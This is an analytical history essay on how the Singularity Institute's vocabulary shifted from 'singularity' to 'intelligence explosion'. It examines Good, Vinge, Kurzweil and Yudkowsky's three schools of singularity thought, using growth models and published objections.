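# From "singularity" to "intelligence explosion": how the Singularity Institute changed its terms, 2007–2013

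## The Institute and the two terms before 2007

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was an American nonprofit concerned with machines that could increase their own intelligence. It was founded in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. Between those dates, its leaders came to prefer the term "intelligence explosion" to "singularity", which they had used at first. Mathematicians and physicists use "singularity" for a point where a function or a theory breaks down, and some writers on the future had borrowed it for a coming break in human history. "Intelligence explosion" comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design still better ones and leave human intelligence far behind. On a common account, the Institute dropped "singularity" to protect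 its credibility, after the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book had tied the word to exponential technology curves. How accurate that account is depends partly on what each term already meant to different groups of people.

### Good's argument of 1965

Good (1916–2009), a codebreaker in the Second World War, published the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper in the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*. He opened by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

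Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argues that, because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. He concludes that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

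The first step of Good's argument is better supported than its conclusion. He assumes that people have managed to build an ultraintelligent machine. A designer far better than people should manage at least as much, and presumably something better, which gives one improved generation. An explosion needs a long run of generations, each gaining enough on the last that the series does not peter out, and Good supports this only with the word "unquestionably". The Institute devoted a whole report to this gap in 2013. The argument also leaves out how anyone would build the first machine. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century. He was wrong, but the failed date does not affect his conditional claim that such a machine, if built, would lead to better ones.

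Good had been developing the idea for at least six years. Stafforini's *Irving John Good*, a page of quotations, reproduces a passage from a 1959 report in which a good enough machine designs a better one, an "explosion" follows, and the outcome may be utopia or extermination. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) gives the fullest early version, in stages. People first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They then build one with that of a baby, at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They educate this last machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and much more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

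He also considered two obstacles in 1962. One was that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. The other was that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that there was none. The 1962 essay describes an explosion of science, advancing faster than ever before, which he changed to an explosion of intelligence in 1965.

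### What Vinge and Kurzweil meant by "singularity"

In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, dated his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" to a magazine piece of January 1983. Ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, predicted that technology would create minds greater than human within thirty years. It listed four routes: computers that "wake up", computer networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Such minds would speed up progress and create still more intelligent minds in less time. Vinge called the event a singularity because it is a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", partly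 because a superior mind need not be a fast version of ours. He doubted that a dog's mind run at enormous speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight. Vinge quoted Good at length and credited him with the essence of the runaway, but thought Good had stopped short of the disturbing part, which was that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits.

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, defined the Singularity more broadly, as a "future period" in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it permanently transforms human life. He based this on what he called the law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, progress exponentially. He estimated that the rate at which one basic technical approach replaces another doubles every decade, and inferred that the twenty-first century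 would bring on the order of twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of its opening years. He treated machines that surpass human intelligence as one result of this general trend, and expected people to merge with them until no distinction remained between human and machine. Kurzweil conceded that growth rates would stay finite, though growth would look vertical to unenhanced humans. He also held that our ability to model reality lets us say meaningful things about that future, whereas Vinge had written of science-fiction writers running into "an opaque wall".

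### The people and the organisation

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Institute on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky, then twenty, had written the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" at seventeen, and he wrote the Institute's early technical documents as a research fellow. Until 2006, the Institute told the tax authorities that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for a machine with benevolent goals. This statement of purpose did not include the word "Singularity" from the Institute's name.

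The Institute was small, and its character changed with its managers. Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004, and in February 2005 the Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. The investor Peter Thiel led a drive that matched donations up to $100,000 between December 2005 and February 2006. From 2006 the Institute held an annual public conference, the Singularity Summit. Michael Vassar took over as president in 2009.

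Luke Muehlhauser, who later led the Institute when it changed its name, joined it on 1 September 2011. He was still a new research fellow when Anissimov (2011) introduced him to supporters in *Interview with New MIRI Research Fellow Luke Muehlhauser*, but he had become executive director by the end of the year. The Computer History Museum's speaker profile, *Luke Muehlhauser*, credits him in one sentence with articles on "intelligence explosion theory" and a "Singularity FAQ", so both terms were evidently in use at the same time.

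In the copy of the September 2011 interview on MIRI's website, Anissimov's questions refer to the "Machine Intelligence Research Institute", a name that did not exist until sixteen months later. Somebody must have put the new name into old pages, so copies that outsiders made at the time are more reliable evidence of the Institute's early language.

### Why the founders chose "singularity"

The name described what the founders wanted to bring about. *The Plan to Singularity*, which Yudkowsky posted to several mailing lists on 1 January 2000, defined the Singularity as "the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence". He planned to reach it by building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less capable than a person but redesigns itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gains each time, until it passes the human level. He wanted it finished by 2010 and preferably by 2005,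 because he feared that nanotechnological weapons might otherwise destroy humanity first. The work needed full-time staff and tax-deductible donations, so he proposed a nonprofit called a "Singularity Institute" to provide "Singularity infrastructure".

For years, official statements continued to describe the Singularity as something to build rather than as an exponential trend. When the Institute received tax exemption in the spring of 2001, Yudkowsky sent a notice to the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that ran a news site. The text, in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, gives the long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching the seed AI. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*, announced a new page titled "Why Work Toward the Singularity". In April 2004 a blogger, Nova (2004), in *[Prospective]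 The Singularity Institute*, copied a passage from the Institute's website in which it called itself a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity".

The passage in Nova's copy also draws on both Vinge and Good. It follows Vinge in saying that our model of the future breaks down once smarter-than-human minds exist, and compares this to the way physics breaks down at the centre of a black hole. It then gives Good's argument, without his phrase "intelligence explosion", that technology is a product of intelligence, so the first smarter minds can make smarter ones, which can make still smarter ones. Like Vinge, the Institute thought such minds could come from enhanced brains or links between brains and computers as well as from AI.

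The Institute's founders used "singularity" for the arrival of the first mind above the human level, so it is only roughly right that the early Institute used the word to mean an intelligence explosion. Self-improvement was both the means of reaching that point and the reason to expect much more afterwards. Good's explosion starts only once a machine far surpasses every human being, whereas Yudkowsky's seed AI was to start improving itself while still below the human level. The plan of 2000 called the definition above "old" and also gave a second one, in which the Singularity, as a goal, was the existence of at least one transhuman mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe.

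The word "singularity" probably also had a practical use, since it already had a following. Yudkowsky had run a mailing list for "Singularitarians" since March 1999, and the plan relied on rich converts in Silicon Valley. He considered toning the idea down to avoid frightening people. His answer was "maybe" for introductory pages and printed material, but no for the advanced websites, because he expected likely opponents to accuse the project of plotting the end of humanity anyway. His worry at that date was hostility from people who disliked technology. The passage doesn't suggest that he feared academics would find the word silly or readers would take it to mean something else.

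### A word with three arguments behind it

Yet Yudkowsky knew that readers took "Singularity" to mean something else. In December 1999 a columnist in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* had described it as rapid change and steeply rising processing power. Yudkowsky replied in a letter, *The True Name of the Singularity*, published in March 2000, four months before the Institute existed. He objected that this was not the historical meaning, "although nowadays it's often used that way", and said the word meant the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the resulting failure of our predictions. Much later, he recalled on his website that the term had "a much narrower meaning" when the Institute began, but his letter shows that this meaning was already disputed five years before Kurzweil's book.

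The letter also explains how the meanings became confused. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. If programs running on those computers take over the research, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, then three. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, so in theory the speed becomes infinite at a definite date. This growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the rate of increase is proportional to the square of the level already reached. In exponential growth the rate is proportional to the level itself, so the doubling time stays constant and the value is finite at every date. Yudkowsky called the infinite version a half-serious speculation. But it was a singularity in the mathematical sense, and its graph resembled others that rose steeply for reasons unconnected with intelligence. World population, he noted,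 fitted a hyperbola that reached infinity in 2029. People who saw such charts under the heading "singularity" had no obvious way to tell whether the growth had anything to do with intelligence.

The early writers made these ideas easy to confuse. Vinge and Kurzweil both quote a remark that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam attributed to John von Neumann, about accelerating progress that seems to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge comments that von Neumann still seems to have had normal progress in mind, whereas Vinge himself considers superhuman minds essential. Kurzweil treats the remark as an early recognition of exponential growth. Vinge also used the term loosely. He based his thirty-year forecast on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he described the essence of the Singularity as superhuman intelligence in one place and as the intellectual runaway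 in another. Even Good wrote that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way", according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations.

The Institute's people also associated with Kurzweil. His book's section on exponential versus linear growth opens with an epigraph from Michael Anissimov, whom the Institute had made its advocacy director in 2004. Anissimov predicts a "fundamental discontinuity" when the first transhuman intelligence begins "recursive self-improvement", repeatedly using its own ability to raise that ability. The section itself is about a rate of progress that doubles every decade, and about forecasters who wrongly expect that rate to stay constant.

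By 2007, someone who said that the singularity was coming might be extrapolating a curve of technological progress, denying that we can see past the first superhuman minds, or claiming that a machine able to design machines would set off a chain of better ones. These claims need different evidence. A long stall in computer hardware would count heavily against Kurzweil's curves but would not affect Good's conditional. Kurzweil's detailed forecasts for the century are hard to reconcile with Vinge's view that our models fail. An organisation with "Singularity" in its name could expect objections to all three claims, including some its founders had never made.

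## The three schools of singularity in the 2007 essay

In September 2007 Yudkowsky stopped disputing the true meaning of "singularity" and began sorting the arguments that people made under the word. In a mailing-list message of March 2002, he had insisted that the meaning he defended in his letter of 2000 was correct "by definition", and had dismissed the "acceleration" version as "a noncanonical mutant spinoff meme". The 2007 essay listed that version first among three schools of thought, with its own argument.

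He presented the list at the second Singularity Summit, which drew about six hundred people to San Francisco on the weekend of 8 September. Bailey (2007) covered the talk for *Reason* magazine in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* The written version, *Three Major Singularity Schools*, appeared on the Institute's blog. MIRI still keeps the entry online, dated 30 September.

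Yudkowsky (2007) gives each school a modest core claim and an ambitious strong claim, and names its advocates. The essay is under a thousand words long and mostly asserts these claims, so readers have to do some reconstruction to tell the premises from the conclusions.

### Accelerating change

The core claim of this school is about what people expect:

1. People expect the future to bring roughly as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes.
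2. Technological change feeds on itself, so it speeds up. It is faster today than 500 years ago, and it was faster then than 5,000 years ago.
3. Therefore the recent past is an unreliable guide to how much change is coming.

The strong claim adds that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so we can predict with fair precision when new technologies, including AI, will arrive. The advocates Yudkowsky lists are Kurzweil, the futurist John Smart and, with a question mark after the name, Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*.

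Kurzweil had tried to derive the curve from the feedback. In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he assumes that the speed of computation V is proportional to the world's knowledge W, so V = c₁W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the speed of computation, so dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution, W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), is exponential. The result depends on simple proportionality, because other kinds of feedback give other curves. Kurzweil's own data were steeper than this model. He found that computer power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by the time he wrote, so the growth rate was rising.

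Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, questioned at the same Summit whether change was accelerating. According to Bailey, he said that world economic output had grown at a fairly steady 1.6 per cent a year for a century and that life expectancy showed no acceleration either. Growth at a steady percentage is still exponential, so the output figure is evidence against a rising growth rate, not against exponential growth. Kurzweil replied that he was mainly projecting information technology, and that output figures ignore improvements in quality. For example, an Apple II cost $2,275 in 1977, and a far more capable iMac cost $1,149 thirty years later.

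The strong claim also needs a way to get a date from a curve. An older calculation from the Extropians, a movement of technological optimists that grew up around a magazine founded in 1988, shows how this was usually done. In *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, Krieger, Forste and colleagues estimated the brain's raw capacity at 10¹⁷ bits a second, from 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing up to 1,000 times a second. They reckoned that for the cost of hiring one engineer, a firm in 1998 could buy about a hundred personal computers, which together managed 2 × 10¹² bits a second, 50,000 times less than the brain. If performance for the price doubles every two years, sixteen doublings close the gap in 32 years, around 2030.

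Such a calculation estimates when the hardware will be available. It can be used to estimate when AI will arrive only if AI requires nothing more than enough computing power. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued in *The Singularity* that the history of the field showed software to be the biggest bottleneck, and that hardware trends were therefore a poor guide to when AI would arrive.

### Event horizon

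The second school Yudkowsky describes bases its argument on intelligence instead of trends. Its first premise is that humans have been the most intelligent beings on the planet for the last hundred thousand years, and that human brains produced all our social and technological progress. Its second is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, through AI or through direct links between brains and computers. Its core claim, drawn from these premises, is that the future will differ in kind from the past and will be "weirder by far than most science fiction".

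The strong claim also assumes that nobody can know what a mind would do without being at least as intelligent as that mind. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who knew where Deep Blue would move could play chess at its level. Since humans would be less intelligent than a superhuman mind, the future after its creation would be "absolutely unpredictable". The example supports a narrower conclusion, since a weak player who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict that it will win.

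At the Summit, Yudkowsky explained the school's name through Vinge's comparison with a black hole, which has a boundary that outside observers cannot see past. Vinge is the only advocate the essay lists, and he may not have fully held the strong claim. He wrote in his 1993 paper that we must discard our old models, but he also forecast what would come afterwards, writing that developments once expected in "a million years", if ever, would likely happen in the next century.

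### Intelligence explosion

Yudkowsky named two advocates for the remaining school, Good and himself. Its core claim restates the version of Good's argument that the Institute's website already carried in 2004:

1. Intelligence is the source of technology.
2. Technology can significantly improve on human intelligence, creating minds smarter than the smartest existing humans.
3. Therefore smarter minds can produce better technology for improving minds, which closes the loop and creates a positive feedback cycle.

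Yudkowsky's main example is people with brain-computer interfaces, who would probably use their improved intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces. In a five-minute talk the same year, he called an AI that rewrites its own source code the "purest case", so he still thought of AI as the typical route.

The strong claim is that the cycle "goes FOOM", his word for a very fast rise. He compares it to a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement in intelligence triggering "an average of >1.000 further improvements of similar magnitude". The figure means slightly more than one, though readers in countries that write a thousand with a point may misread it. The zeros show that one is an exact threshold. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 more, a series that starts with one improvement totals about ten before it dies out. If the average is 1.1, each round is a tenth larger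 than the last, and the hundredth round after the first contains nearly fourteen thousand improvements. Physicists call this average the multiplication factor, and the Institute discussed it again in its 2013 report.

Even with an average above one, the process could be slow, because each round might take a century. So the strong claim needs a second premise, that progress comes to run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. At the Summit, Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a mind that runs a million times faster than ours and does a year's thinking every 31 seconds. A third premise is that the physical limits are far away. From these three premises, he concludes that the process reaches superintelligence, meaning minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones, before it hits those limits.

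He did not always distinguish the two claims. In the five-minute talk he said that "if you can improve intelligence even a little, the process accelerates", and compared the situation to a pen balanced on its end, which falls all the way once it tilts. But a loop in which each improvement leads to an average of 0.9 further improvements is also positive feedback, and it stops. The pen illustrates the strong claim, and the core claim gives no reason to think that intelligence behaves that way.

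Chalmers later stated Good's argument more carefully, and his version falls between the two. He supposes that there will be AI of at least human level within centuries, AI more intelligent than any human within decades after that, and then AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters", his term for obstacles such as disasters, a lack of motivation, or active prevention. His argument ends in superintelligence, as Yudkowsky's strong claim does, but it does not require a sudden rise.

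### Why a definition is not enough

Yudkowsky left many other accounts of the Singularity off the list because they usually lacked separate premises and conclusions. In his view, a school of thought, or even a thesis, needed "an internal structure of argument, not just a definition". This requirement is reasonable because evidence can count against an argument's premises, while a definition only describes how somebody uses a word.

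His example of a failure is the Extropians' definition of the Singularity as an inflection point, when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. He asks what makes this moment interesting apart from its definition, and what would follow from it.

The criticism is only half fair, because Krieger and colleagues did give reasons to expect such a moment. A new technology such as agriculture supports a larger population, and with more people thinking, the next technology comes sooner. Eventually progress approaches fundamental limits, such as the speed of light, and slows, so it must be fastest at some point in between. Yudkowsky may have known a less detailed version of the FAQ, since the surviving copy includes later edits by the owner of its host website. The words he puts in quotation marks nearly match a one-line paraphrase in Transhuman Page's *The Singularity*, which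 leaves out the reasoning.

But his question about consequences still has no answer. Any growth that speeds up and then levels off has a steepest moment, whether it levels off slightly above present technology or a million times beyond it, so we cannot infer what the world will be like then just from knowing that the moment will come. Yudkowsky's own 2002 statement, which settled the matter "by definition", would not answer the question much better.

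He was more annoyed by what he called the "dreaded fourth meaning of the Singularity", or apocalyptism. He imagined someone who reads a blog post about a newspaper article about the Singularity, picks up none of the three theses, and concludes that some "crazy nerds" are waiting for "some kind of unspecified huge nerd thing" and that it is all "geek religion". Nobody advocates apocalyptism, which is a belief about the sort of people who talk about the Singularity. It leaves out what they expect and why, so a reader can reject their view without learning what it is.

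Yudkowsky treated the comparison with religion as a misreading by outsiders, but insiders made it too, as a joke. The Transhuman Page quotes a mock glossary that defines the Singularity as "The Techno-Rapture". Outsiders could also both confuse the schools and suspect a religion. The science writer John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he recalled that the interview went badly because he had taken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil. The same piece opens by comparing Yudkowsky's beliefs about machines with a geneticist's belief that Jesus rose from the dead.

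### How the core claims agree and the strong claims conflict

Yudkowsky's main logical point is that the three core claims support one another, but the three strong claims tend to contradict one another. He doesn't show why the core claims do so, but the reasoning is easy to supply. If technological progress speeds up further progress, technology will probably improve on human intelligence sooner than people expect, and both of the other schools depend on that improvement. If smarter minds then make themselves even smarter, change accelerates further and the future becomes stranger.

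The three core claims support each other, but Yudkowsky told the Summit audience that the schools "don't imply each other or require each other". Technology might accelerate for centuries without producing a mind above the human level. Superhuman minds might exist and baffle us but find it too hard to improve themselves further. So someone can accept all three core claims, or reject one and still accept the others.

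To show how the schools conflict, Yudkowsky gives the example of a person who extrapolates Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. The strong event-horizon claim rules out such predictions because they require guessing what a superhuman mind will do. According to the strong intelligence-explosion claim, they assume far too slow a pace, because progress will by then run at transistor speed. Yudkowsky leaves it to the reader to notice that these two claims also conflict with each other. The strong intelligence-explosion claim forecasts a rapid rise to superintelligence after smarter-than-human minds appear, and the strong event-horizon claim allows no forecasts about that period.

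Suppose that computing speed has been doubling every two years, and that smarter-than-human machines then take over the design of computers. One forecaster expects doublings to keep taking two years. Another expects each doubling to take less time than the last, as in the series in Yudkowsky's letter of 2000, which he had been using since the 1990s.

| Years after the machines take over | Speed if doublings always take two years | Speed if doublings take 2, 1, ½, ¼ … years | Strong event-horizon claim |
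|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no forecast |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | no forecast |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | no forecast |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 | no forecast |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 | no forecast |
| 4 | 4 | no finite limit | no forecast |

The figures for the shortening doublings follow the curve 4/(4 − t), where t is the number of years elapsed. For the first two years, the forecasters could not tell from the doublings which of them was right. Three months before year four ends, their forecasts differ by a factor of more than four. Anyone who accepts the strong event-horizon claim must reject both forecasts.

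Only the illustration reaches infinity, since in the essay the ascent stops at physical limits. Chalmers makes the same reservation about the series, and adds that it describes a speed explosion, in which machines become faster without becoming more intelligent. He regards this as logically independent of an intelligence explosion, though the two could happen together. If each new machine were twice as fast as the last and also 10 per cent more intelligent, then after four doublings, at 3.75 years, the machines would be sixteen times as fast and 46 per cent more intelligent.

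There is also reason to doubt that the doublings would shorten so neatly. When the series was new, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) argued in *Singularity* that if the doubling time depends on how much thinking goes into hardware research, it should have shortened over the previous half century as more people took up that research. He believed it had not, but asked whether anyone had figures. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the scenario as a "least-case argument" and expected the real path to have several sharp spikes.

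He later explained why we should expect steady doublings while humans still do the designing. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a late 2008 post, he guessed that giving Intel's engineers much better or much worse computers would change an eighteen-month doubling time by only a month or so, because computing power is not what holds the engineers back. If he is right, we can learn little from past doublings about a process in which the computers do the thinking, but his argument doesn't show that such a process would follow the series in the table.

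The word "tend" in Yudkowsky's claim matters because the strong claims conflict only about the period after smarter-than-human minds arrive. A forecaster can follow the exponential curve until then and switch models afterward, as Yudkowsky did in the 1990s. In the text that Hanson quotes, Yudkowsky extrapolates "the old rate of progress" until computers equal humans in about 2035, and only then begins the shortening series.

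Still, the advocates disagreed in practice. In his introduction to the subject, *What is the Singularity?*, Smart (2001) expected technological change to become "effectively instantaneous" to biological humans, but rejected the proposal that humans could not comprehend what came afterwards. He also gave the date as 20 to 140 years away, depending on which expert one believed, which is far less exact than the "fair precision" of the strong claim that Yudkowsky assigned to Smart's school.

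### Sorting the meanings and keeping the word

Yudkowsky wrote that he found it "very annoying" when people mashed the three schools into "Singularity paste". Bailey's article does this mildly, although he had just heard the talk. It describes the Institute as trying to ensure that the AI "spawned by exponentially accelerating information technology" will be friendly to humans, which ties the Institute's concern to Kurzweil's trend. Yudkowsky's remedy is to distinguish the schools. He keeps the word "Singularity" and calls all three, including his own, schools of "Singularity thought".

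Yudkowsky did, however, give up his claim to the original meaning of "Singularity". In 2002 he had claimed Vinge's definition as his own and treated it as the only correct one. The 2007 essay gives Vinge's event horizon as the original meaning but lists Yudkowsky under the intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky goes further on an undated overview page of his website, which links to the essay, where he tells readers to "forget the word". According to Futurismic's *The three schools of Singularitarianism*, Anissimov used the three schools to argue, after the announcement of Singularity University, that the word "singularity" had lost any useful meaning.

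Others used the essay to explain the word "singularity" and kept using the word. The Extropian philosopher Max More had a rival list, a numbered set of singularities in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*. Chalmers called Yudkowsky's classification useful, then chose "singularity" as his own term for Good's intelligence explosion. The Institute did not keep strictly to the essay's distinctions either. In 2010 Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that later authors had called Good's intelligence explosion "the Singularity". They cited Kurzweil and Vinge, whose views the essay had separated from Good's. A year later the Institute's *FAI FAQ draft*, on "Friendly AI", still asked "What is the Singularity?" and answered with the three schools, now listing the intelligence explosion first.

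## Objections to the three-way division

Some commenters on the *FAI FAQ draft* doubted that the subject divides neatly into three. The draft said that people could mean many things by a technological singularity, and that it would explain just three. One reader asked whether there were really any others. Another thought many versions were hybrids and gave Kurzweil's as an example, because AI is a major part of his Singularity and his book makes points about prediction similar to Vinge's.

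### Authors who belong to several schools

The reader was right about Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near* he describes machines that gain access to their own designs and improve them in a faster and faster cycle, and he says his formula for accelerating progress predicts exactly this. He also uses the phrase "event horizon" for a limit that is hard to see past, although he thinks we can still reason about what lies beyond it, as physicists reason about the inside of a black hole.

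Vinge's 1993 paper also combines all three ideas. He bases his date on the trend in hardware progress, and says he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He uses Good's mechanism to describe what happens next, with each generation of minds creating the next "on a still-shorter time scale". He only then introduces the "opaque wall", the idea Yudkowsky's essay associates with him. The philosopher David Roden, in a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses* (edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012), credits Vinge with the idea of "a technologically led intelligence explosion", which would put him in Good's school.

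The essay is open to this objection because it lists advocates under each school, and nobody appears twice. Later summaries simplified the lists further. An entry on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, gives one name per school: Kurzweil, Vinge and Good.

The best reply is that the essay classifies arguments, and one person can use several. Yudkowsky (2007) called the schools "logically distinct" and said that their core claims support each other, so we should expect some people to believe all three. An author who combines schools is a problem for the typology only if we can't tell which claims belong to which school, and with Kurzweil we can. He holds the strong claim about accelerating change and something like the core claims of the other two schools. He rejects their strong claims, since he makes forecasts about the period after superhuman machines arrive and expects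 his curve of accelerating change to continue through it.

Separating Vinge's claims is more useful, because it reveals a tension between two of them. His use of the hardware curve creates no conflict, since he relies on it only until superhuman minds arrive, and the strong claims conflict only about what happens after that. But for the later period he predicts a runaway, "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and also says that we can't see what is coming. If we could foresee nothing about that period, he could not predict that change would be fast.

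Vinge had largely resolved this tension nine years before Yudkowsky's essay. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* explains that Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea in 1998. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and a two-week open discussion followed on the Extropians' mailing list. In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had pointed out that people used "singularity" for at least three things, namely very steep growth, superintelligence and unpredictability. Vinge replied that the steep growth, which Bostrom called "verticality", was only a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence.

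Vinge still had an intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable. But over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a less extreme picture more plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is no deeper than a person but can draw on extraordinarily good intuition. Hanson wrote during the discussion that Vinge had "mostly satisfied" him that Vinge didn't mean "unknowable" literally. This milder view is close to the core claim of the event-horizon school, so Yudkowsky's placement of Vinge there was reasonable, but Vinge had already softened the strong claim listed beside his name.

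The school's name has a weaker basis in Vinge's writing. A commenter on the 2011 draft objected that his 1993 paper mentions neither black holes nor event horizons. The same commenter found that Wikipedia credited him with the black-hole comparison by citing the Institute's own website, which gave no source. Vinge did say in the 1998 discussion that he had taken "singularity" as a metaphor from general relativity, but he meant a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description is needed. In physics, that describes the singularity, not the event horizon. As a commenter on the draft pointed out, physics can predict what happens to an object that crosses the horizon, and breaks down only at or near the singularity inside. The difference matters for the strong claim because nobody outside a horizon can see past it, however clever they are, whereas someone whose model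 has failed can look for a better one.

### Is an intelligence explosion just accelerating change?

The accelerating change and intelligence explosion schools both base their forecasts on a feedback loop. If it is the same loop, an intelligence explosion might be only the late, steep part of accelerating change.

One commenter on the draft strengthened the objection by arguing that the loop does not close at any particular moment. The commenter said that people have designed computers with the help of computers for decades, and that the human share of the work is gradually shrinking. A gradual handover would produce a different growth curve than a sudden takeoff after machines reach the human level.

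A simple model shows how much of this to accept. Let T be the level of technology. Suppose that with only human designers it would grow at a constant rate r, and let K be the level at which machines contribute as much to design as people do. If contributions simply add up, then

dT/dt = rT(1 + T/K).

While T is far below K, the second term in the bracket hardly matters, and growth is almost exponential. Once T is far above K, the growth rate is roughly proportional to T², so growth is hyperbolic and the doublings get shorter, as in Yudkowsky's account. One equation can therefore describe both schools' growth, with no sharp boundary between them.

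Suppose that human designers alone would double T every two years, and that T starts at a thousandth of K. After ten years, technology has improved 33-fold, compared with 32-fold without machines' help. That difference would be hard to detect in real data. After eighteen years, the improvement is about 1,050-fold instead of 512-fold, and machines contribute slightly more than people. Just before the end of the twentieth year, T reaches infinity in the equation, so in reality some limit that the equation leaves out must stop T from getting there.

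The objection is therefore right that an intelligence explosion can grow out of accelerating change, but two differences remain. First, throughout the technological past, better tools went to designers whose brains stayed much the same, while in an intelligence explosion the designers themselves improve. Second, past trends give less support to a forecast of an explosion. Extending an exponential curve assumes that the curve will continue, whereas predicting an explosion requires knowing K and whether improvements get harder to find as designers get better. Neither can be inferred from ten years of almost perfect exponential growth, and the model assumes that improvements don't get harder to find.

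In his 1998 answers, Vinge described how the hardware trend could hold while the explosion failed. He imagined a rule, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", by which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Twenty doublings would then make the hardware a million times more powerful but raise the effectiveness of the software by only twenty equal steps. He didn't claim that the rule was true. He also thought that hardware progress depended on machine intelligence, writing in 1993 that if machines never "wake up", the hardware curves would start to flatten because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of design.

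Critics also need the distinction. In the 2012 collection, Theodore Modis argues that the Singularity Kurzweil describes in his book cannot happen, because natural growth that looks exponential eventually turns out to follow an S-curve. Starting from the bend in Kurzweil's curve, he calculates that an S-curve allows only about ten times the growth already achieved. If he is right, Kurzweil's dates are wrong, and the first machine of the kind Good described may come late or never. But this would not refute Good's conditional claim about what such a machine would do if somebody built it. In the next chapter, Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti make nearly the opposite objection. They find none of the philosophical arguments against human-like AI compelling, but doubt that surpassing human intelligence would be easy once such AI existed. Their objection applies to Good's claim, and Kurzweil's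 curves for computing power could still be right.

Forethought's more recent *Three types of intelligence explosion* starts from Good's argument and distinguishes explosions by their feedback loops. In its "full-stack" version, the loop includes the wider industrial base as well as AI design. As a loop includes more of the economy, an intelligence explosion looks more like general technological acceleration, and Good's short argument about machines designing machines becomes less adequate to support it.

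### Good's machines and Yudkowsky's enhanced people

The essay names Good as an advocate of a school whose core claim covers any technology that improves on human intelligence and whose main example is people with brain-computer interfaces, but Good wrote about machines. The example is closer to the work of Vinge, who spent much of his 1993 paper on "intelligence amplification". Vinge thought this was a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because evolution has solved the hardest problems of building a human mind. He proposed letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments.

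In Yudkowsky's defence, Good's reasoning does not depend on what the minds are made of. It requires a mind that can design minds, and a kind of mind that such design can improve. Brains may meet both conditions, which would make Good's argument a special case of the essay's. Others also extended the argument to brains. In the 2012 collection, David Pearce's chapter "The Biointelligence Explosion" described "biohackers" editing first single genes and eventually hundreds, in "a positive feedback loop of mutual enhancement".

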